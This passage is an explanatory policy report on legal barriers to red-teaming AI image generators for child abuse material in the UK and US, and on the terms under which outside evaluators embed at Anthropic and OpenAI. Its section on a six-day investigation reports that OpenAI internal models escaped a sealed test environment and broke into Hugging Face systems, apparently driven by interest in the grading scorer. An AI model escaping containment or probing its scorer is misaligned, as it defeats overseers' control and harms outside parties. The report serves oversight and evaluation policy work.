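The government doesn't appear to have published any regulations, opened a public consultation on them or named a tester. A British developer that tested its model directly today would therefore have no more protection than before the act.

The offense of making or possessing a tool built to generate abuse images wasn't in force in August 2026 either. Ministers should have the testing regulations ready when the offense takes effect, since an organization that holds such a tool for study will then need the defense. The factsheet lists protecting such organizations as one of the defense's purposes. It also says the offense is aimed at people who optimize models for abuse and won't criminalize ordinary AI developers.

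Many of the leading models run on servers in the United States, which creates another problem that UK regulations can't solve. If an authorized tester in London gets one of these models to produce an illegal image, the image may exist on an American company's computer before it reaches Britain, and the UK defense doesn't bind American prosecutors. The developer could reduce the risk by installing a copy of the model at a secure UK site and keeping its American staff away from the results, but it would have to trust that site with the model, which is among its most valuable property.

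### Conditions under design

AISI and the Home Office plan to design the conditions with experts from industry, child safety organizations, law enforcement and universities. Their stated aims are to prevent leaks, set clear limits on testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. The November announcement also included a promise to protect sensitive data. In the House of Lords debate on 27 November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" without describing them.

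Preventing leaks should be simpler than in biology, because there is much less reason to keep the output. Once a trained analyst has confirmed what an image is, a written record of the request, the model version and the verdict would usually be enough. Before deleting the image, the tester could compute its digital fingerprint and give that to the IWF, so that online services could recognize and block any leaked copy.

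The limits on testing could include a maximum number of attempts, a ban on photographs of real children, and a rule for when to stop. Testers' wellbeing depends partly on how much they have to see. Software can sort most images and blur the rest, though someone has to check for mistakes. Testers should at least get advance warning and the right to leave a project, which some data-labeling firms offer their workers.

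AISI and Thorn have meanwhile published a safety protocol for developers and platforms that host other people's models. According to AISI's summary, it sets out principles for designing models that are harder to misuse and suggests how platforms can monitor misuse, control access and respond. It also lists unsolved technical problems, including how to detect CSAM reliably in training data and model outputs. The protocol is meant to help companies act on test results and address risks that testing doesn't cover. But it is voluntary guidance and can't authorize a test, so for now companies still can't lawfully obtain those results.

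### The legal risk in the United States

US federal law on child sexual abuse material has no exception for red teaming. It bans computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child in sexually explicit conduct, as well as images altered to show an identifiable child in such conduct. Possession alone carries up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the image shows a child under 12. A separate law bans obscene images of children, including drawings, whether or not the child exists.

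Someone who has fewer than three images has a defense to possession if they promptly destroy the images or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. That might protect a tester who comes across one image by accident. It would do little to protect testers in a planned test, which needs repeated attempts and perhaps a colleague to check the results.

In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on "virtual" child pornography as unconstitutional, so some images of wholly invented children may be lawful if they aren't obscene. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man for possessing obscene AI images at home, relying on an older ruling about private possession, and the government appealed. British law is stricter. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how the two countries differ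 and what that means for investigators.

None of this helps a company much, because its servers aren't a private home and its testers can't know before they generate an image whether a court would consider it obscene or indistinguishable from an image of a real child.

For *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Stanford researchers Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Liu (2025) interviewed 52 people, including educators, police officers and staff of online platforms. They concluded that legal risk was hampering mainstream AI companies' efforts to red-team their models for CSAM. This is better evidence than general claims about researchers' fears, because it comes partly from people who work on the problem. But interviews can't show how many weaknesses a direct test would have found, and companies have an interest in blaming the law for gaps in their testing.

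Riana Pfefferkorn, one of the three, has proposed that Congress create a legal safe harbor for companies that test their models for CSAM in good faith. Its purpose is similar to that of the UK defense. Its effect would depend on whether companies had to apply for approval before testing, as in Britain, or could test first and prove good faith later. Requiring approval in advance seems right here, as it does for biology, and the companies that most need to test are few and easy to identify.

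Most states have their own laws against AI-generated abuse images, so a federal safe harbor would also have to override those laws to protect testers from state prosecution. It would need to address online services' duty to report apparent child pornography to NCMEC as well. Otherwise a company might have to report its own red team, and investigators could waste time looking for a child who doesn't exist.

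### What the Grok scandal does and doesn't support

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate included pictures of people in swimwear, so many of the images may have been legal. However, a UK minister said in a parliamentary exchange in May 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, that a number of the Grok instances were illegal.

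X first limited image generation to paying customers, then announced measures to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026.

Supporters of a safe harbor can reasonably cite the scandal as proof that image tools reach the public with serious weaknesses, but it is weaker evidence that the law prevented xAI from finding this particular weakness. A tester could have asked Grok to undress a consenting adult in a photograph, which would have exposed the main fault without creating an illegal image. xAI could also have decided that a tool that would undress strangers on request wasn't fit to release. Direct testing would have been more useful afterwards, to check whether the new restrictions protected children in every case.

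The Senate responded in January 2026 by passing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes made of them without consent. An earlier bill, introduced in 2025 by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would encourage developers to screen their training data for CSAM and give them limited protection from liability for doing so. Neither bill would authorize anyone to test whether a finished model can produce CSAM, and no federal safe harbor for such testing appears to have become law.

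### Whether authorized testing is worth the risk

Many people will object that authorized testers would create the material that the law exists to suppress. An image may harm a real child by using their likeness, and a leaked one would add to the volume of material that already burdens investigators. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that the IWF and Thorn are among those who fear that AI images make it harder for the police to tell whether a real child is in danger.

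How much illegal material a test produces depends heavily on its design. Suppose a model produces an illegal image in response to 30 percent of a certain kind of request. A tester who made 3,000 attempts would create about 900 images. A tester who stopped at the tenth image would need about 33 attempts and could say that the true rate was probably between one in six and one in two, which is more than enough to justify sending the model back for repair.

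A longer test makes sense only once the model is much safer. If the repaired model fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, and would create about three images on average. Offenders can generate unlimited images from an untested model. According to the factsheet, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the stated increase implies about 13 the year before. Creating a few dozen images in a sealed system and then deleting them seems justifiable if it closes off a popular tool. It would be much harder to justify if the developer already knew about the weakness and hadn't tried to fix it.

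A second worry is that somebody would abuse the defense. An offender might seek a job with an authorized tester, or a company might collect images under the pretext of testing. Advance authorization protects well against such a company, because ministers can refuse an applicant and withdraw permission later. It protects less well against a dishonest employee, so conditions could require background checks, two people in the room, and logs that an outside body inspects. The regulations should also limit the defense to work within the authorization, so that an employee who takes a private copy has no more protection than anyone else.

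Child protection groups, by contrast, complain that the scheme asks too little of companies. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025) reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the reform but wanted testing to be mandatory. Section 111 permits testing but doesn't require it. Members of Parliament raised the question again in January 2026. In an answer of 15 January, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the duty of online services to find and remove CSAM and the new power that would let developers test for weaknesses.

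The best argument for starting with a voluntary scheme is that the government can't require companies to run tests that are still a crime. It must first create a lawful and secure way to test, and small developers might be unable to run such tests safely themselves. But a permanently voluntary scheme would favor companies that don't test, because they avoid the expense of fixing any weaknesses a test might find and can say they didn't know about them. xAI wasn't among the companies that signed the Thorn principles in April 2024, and an optional legal defense gives a company like that no new reason to test. Once authorized testers exist, the government could require that one of them test any powerful image generator before its release.

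Locally run open models are the hardest case because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and adapt it on a computer that no company monitors. According to the factsheet, offenders already optimize ordinary models in this way and sell the results. AISI accepts that checks before release can't fully prevent this, and it plans to study how offenders create, exchange and use the material to find other places to intervene.

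Testing can still help before an open model is released, when the developer has its only chance to find out in time how easily someone could adapt the model to generate abuse images. Adapting the model for such a test would probably count as making an abuse-image generator once that offense is in force, but the offense is on the section 112 list, so an authorized tester could do it. If the model proved easy to adapt, the developer could remove more material from the training data or keep the model behind a monitored service. Hosting platforms could use similar results to decide which models to take down. Testing comes too late for models already on offenders' computers, and the police will have to rely on the new offense of possessing them.

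## Evaluators inside the companies: access, redaction and publication

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside evaluators desks in their offices. An embedded evaluator has employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, so the contract has to cover what the evaluator may take out of the building and what the public may read, as well as which questions the evaluator may ask a model. Embedded evaluators may come across dangerous answers about weapons, but most of the argument so far has been about trade secrets.

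### Before the evaluators moved in

Outside groups used to test models mostly remotely. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let them examine early versions of its models with their own methods. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested GPT-5 remotely in 2025. It disclosed that it had worked under an NDA and that OpenAI had reviewed its report before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the published version left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions.

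METR followed a more restrictive procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report. METR wrote the public report only after each company had approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. An approval rule like this keeps information secret unless the company agrees to release it, whereas a redaction rule lets the evaluator publish it unless the company objects, which can leave a visible gap.

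METR has also reviewed documents that the public sees only in part. In a 2025 review for Anthropic, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions drew on non-public evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. Such a reviewer can vouch for text the public can't see, but the company still chooses which of that text to share.

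Evaluators who work inside the company are more likely to notice what it left out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) dates the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators employee-like access.

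### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Six METR employees now use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto their reports. The company can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

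METR's first long assessment at Anthropic began before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October and included around 15 interviews.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab), Apollo Research (which studies whether models covertly work against their developers) and Goodfire (which studies how models work internally) on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each partner has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one contract in unusual detail.

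| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected evaluations, many transcripts and some safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Equipment | Anthropic's | OpenAI's devices and workspace; Transluce may also use some of its own tools |
| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, apart from free use of AI models | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
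| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in the autumn assessment | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

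OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and the two organizations intend to follow it with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. This is true for at least Transluce, which states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Evaluators can still do thorough work within a limited scope. Apollo Research plans to send six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). If all six work full time, they will do about 100 person-weeks of work, compared with about 28 for METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic. But evaluators with a limited scope have to ask permission to follow a lead outside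 it.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models may keep more information from the public than any redaction. Developers often use their strongest models internally before anyone else can, and Transluce will have access to at least one such model. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full findings, but the public will see only those about released models. The companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* let METR publish some information about their internal models, so a complete ban isn't the only way to protect secrets.

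Evaluators who work without a fee have one less reason to please the developer, but someone else then has to pay their salaries. They also still depend on the developer to give them access for the next assessment. Anthropic pays Accenture, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

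### Reading a record without taking a copy

On-site work changes who holds the evidence. A remote evaluator often keeps prompts, answers and login credentials on its own systems, which gives attackers a second target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole an API key for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

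An evaluator working in the developer's office can read a sensitive record on a company computer without taking a copy away. Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements in other fields. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, reviewers read the other side's source code on its computers and take no copies, and every inspection is logged. For AI companies, Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators only the permissions their task requires, keeping evaluators physically away from unrelated work, and screening whatever leaves the building.

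These controls suit hazardous outputs particularly well. When an evaluator elicits a dangerous answer on site, it stays on a system that the developer already has to protect, and only one party has to delete it. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers tag evaluators' traffic so that staff can filter the alerts it triggers, although traffic used to test those staff would have to be untagged.

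The disadvantage is that the company under examination keeps the evidence. If METR and Anthropic later disagreed about a transcript, Anthropic would have it and METR might have only notes. Other evaluators would also struggle to repeat the work. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

Charnock and colleagues list several options, including putting evaluators' notes in escrow with a third party. A contract could also put copies of the evidence behind each finding in escrow, to be opened only in a dispute. For weapons transcripts, this would create the second copy that on-site work avoids. In that case, it would be better for the developer to promise to preserve the records for a fixed period and for the evaluator to take away a cryptographic hash of each one to detect tampering.

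Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take proprietary knowledge to rivals. Searching evaluators at the door can't prevent this, because they can remember what they read. One measure under discussion would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now has agreements with both companies, so any such ban presumably applies to individuals, not whole organizations.

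Cooling-off periods serve a similar purpose. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessments also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under strong restrictions may in some respects pose less risk to secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly. Their argument is persuasive, but a long cooling-off period would make it harder for small evaluation groups to recruit.

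Reuters reports that another measure under discussion would have company employees observe the evaluators as they work. This could seriously damage an assessment, because few employees would speak freely in front of an observer. Charnock and colleagues expect some staff to tell on-site reviewers about concerns they haven't raised with management. They list such conversations among the risks to the developer's secrets, but the conversations are also one of the best reasons for evaluators to be on site. Logging which files the evaluators open would protect secrets without discouraging anyone from talking.

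### Six days at OpenAI without the model

Evaluators can miss a lot even when they work inside a company, as a 2026 investigation shows. In July, OpenAI's internal models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate on site for six days in July and August.

According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

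The investigators could read transcripts, ask how OpenAI had assembled its datasets, and request a more complete set. From this evidence they identified one of the models' main motivations as "understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that grades a model's work. But a transcript contains only what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. To establish that the scorer caused the behavior, the investigators would have had to run the model again with and without a scorer.

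If the model had escaped in 20 of 100 runs with a scorer and in 2 of 100 without one, that would have been strong evidence that the scorer mattered. Without such runs, the explanation remained a plausible reading of the transcripts. The investigators also couldn't measure how often the model would repeat the behavior, or test for themselves whether a change to the model had reduced it. Without direct access to the infrastructure data, they couldn't independently confirm that the transcripts covered everything the models had done.

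OpenAI had some reason for caution, since rerunning a model that has just broken into another company requires a very secure environment, and six days is little time to build one. But the investigators could have designed the experiments and watched OpenAI run them. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for early tests on models in training, in which the evaluator supplies the tests and the developer runs them.

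More broadly, they propose that embedded evaluators should have the same access as employees who do comparable risk work. A developer could still refuse a request for a specific reason, but it would have to tell the evaluator the reason. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers would then learn that the evaluator had asked to query a model and OpenAI had refused, which is much more informative than a general remark about limited access.

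### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

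That is a respectable reason, but outsiders can't check it. Details of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help competitors build dangerous models sooner, but they are also worth a lot of money to Anthropic. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property. The overlap was unusually large in this assessment because its subject was the pace of Anthropic's research.

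The redactions also prevented readers from offering a better interpretation of the evidence. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

Bot Mutiny reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Readers who want a narrower answer have to rely partly on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

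However, Anthropic's redactions didn't suppress an unwelcome conclusion. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company determined to protect its image would have wanted that finding removed. Its publication is encouraging, though a single case can't show how Anthropic would treat evidence of something far more embarrassing.

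The right METR describes was also broad, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and most of what an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. A company with that right can remove nearly all the evidence from a report without needing a veto. The conclusions stay in, and METR keeps its right to tell readers that evidence is missing.

### Saying when a redaction matters

Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information and leaving editorial control with the evaluator. The evaluator would also state whether any redaction is material to the report's conclusions. METR and Transluce can both do this. Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement with OpenAI. METR's November report includes a table of the important evidence that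 METR could and couldn't discuss.

These statements help readers judge how much they have to take on trust. Both reports contain redactions, but METR's conclusions about Anthropic's research depended heavily on the redacted passages and its conclusions about GPT-5 didn't, so the two reports deserve different levels of confidence.

If an evaluator says only that a redaction matters, readers can't tell whether the missing evidence was reassuring or alarming. Evaluators could often say which without giving away a secret, for example by writing that the redacted evidence raised their estimate of the risk. But METR notes that it couldn't easily describe some of Anthropic's redactions without revealing what it had agreed to withhold. Evaluators must also be willing to embarrass a company whose permission they need for the next assessment.

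Cotra (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the science of how AI might escape human control is too young for outsiders to rely on opaque judgments. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A financial auditor can approve a company's accounts in a sentence because readers know which rules the auditor applied. AI evaluators have no such rules, and other researchers can't help develop them without seeing the evidence.

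This is a strong argument for publishing methods and evidence about how models behave, but a much weaker one for publishing a weapons transcript, where publication itself could cause the harm. Contracts should therefore treat trade secrets and hazardous information differently. Many trade secrets lose their value within a year or two as competitors catch up, so a contract could set a date after which the evaluator may restore passages redacted to protect them. Hazardous information should have no automatic release date. The evaluator would have to label each redaction as either a trade secret or hazardous information.

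### Delays, disputes and early endings

OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), which covers the principles the company issued in September. Whether a delay is justified depends on what the evaluator has found.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is one such policy, and it separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. Transluce tells the developer about security vulnerabilities before it tells the public. These include universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards against biological misuse or hacking. The policy classes most problems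 with a model's behavior as behavioral flaws.

A working jailbreak should stay private until the developer has fixed it. But if the finding is that a model misleads its users, a delay mostly protects the company, while users go on relying on the model. Even a justified delay needs a limit, because developers replace their models every few months and a late report may describe one that nobody uses. The European code of practice's normal maximum of 30 business days would be a reasonable starting point for findings that contain no hazardous detail.

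Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under, which should make its contract easier to compare with others. Charnock and colleagues say the Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined some minimum conditions for them to be credible. Shared minimums matter because developers choose their evaluators. If one group insists on the right to disclose redactions and another doesn't, a developer can hire the second.

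If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or a redaction, Transluce first talks to its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or approach the committee directly if the normal route fails. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so executives can't use redaction to hide unfavorable findings from it. These escalation routes are a large improvement on 2022, when Nathan Labenz lost access to GPT-4 after discussing concerns outside the company.

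But the whole process stays within OpenAI and the foundation that oversees it. Transluce's published terms include no outside arbitrator and no deadline for a decision. Charnock and colleagues propose eventually sending particularly serious unresolved concerns to a government body. For an ordinary dispute over a paragraph, a neutral lawyer or engineer who had signed the same NDA could read the passage and decide within a week.

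Transluce also lists no rule about who may end the pilot early or what happens to the findings if OpenAI ends it. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, as one way to limit reputational and legal risk. Such a clause could make an assessment almost worthless, because a developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were bad. Any contract that includes one should at least let the evaluator announce that the developer withdrew and give the board the findings so far.

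Developers have a better case on legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and an evaluator's notes could likewise be used in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators promise to tell the developer about any legal demand for records, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. An evaluator who took no copies would have less to hand over, although a court could still order the developer to produce its own copies.

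None of these terms would require a developer to act on what it learns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly, and developers to respond publicly, stating which recommendations they intend to adopt and how they plan to carry them out.

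Charnock and colleagues also worry that voluntary assessments expose cooperative companies to bad publicity and lawsuits while shielding those that refuse to take part. A legal requirement would remove the advantage of refusing. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit will only check compliance with the state's rules on safety frameworks, so a company could pass it without hosting an embedded evaluator.
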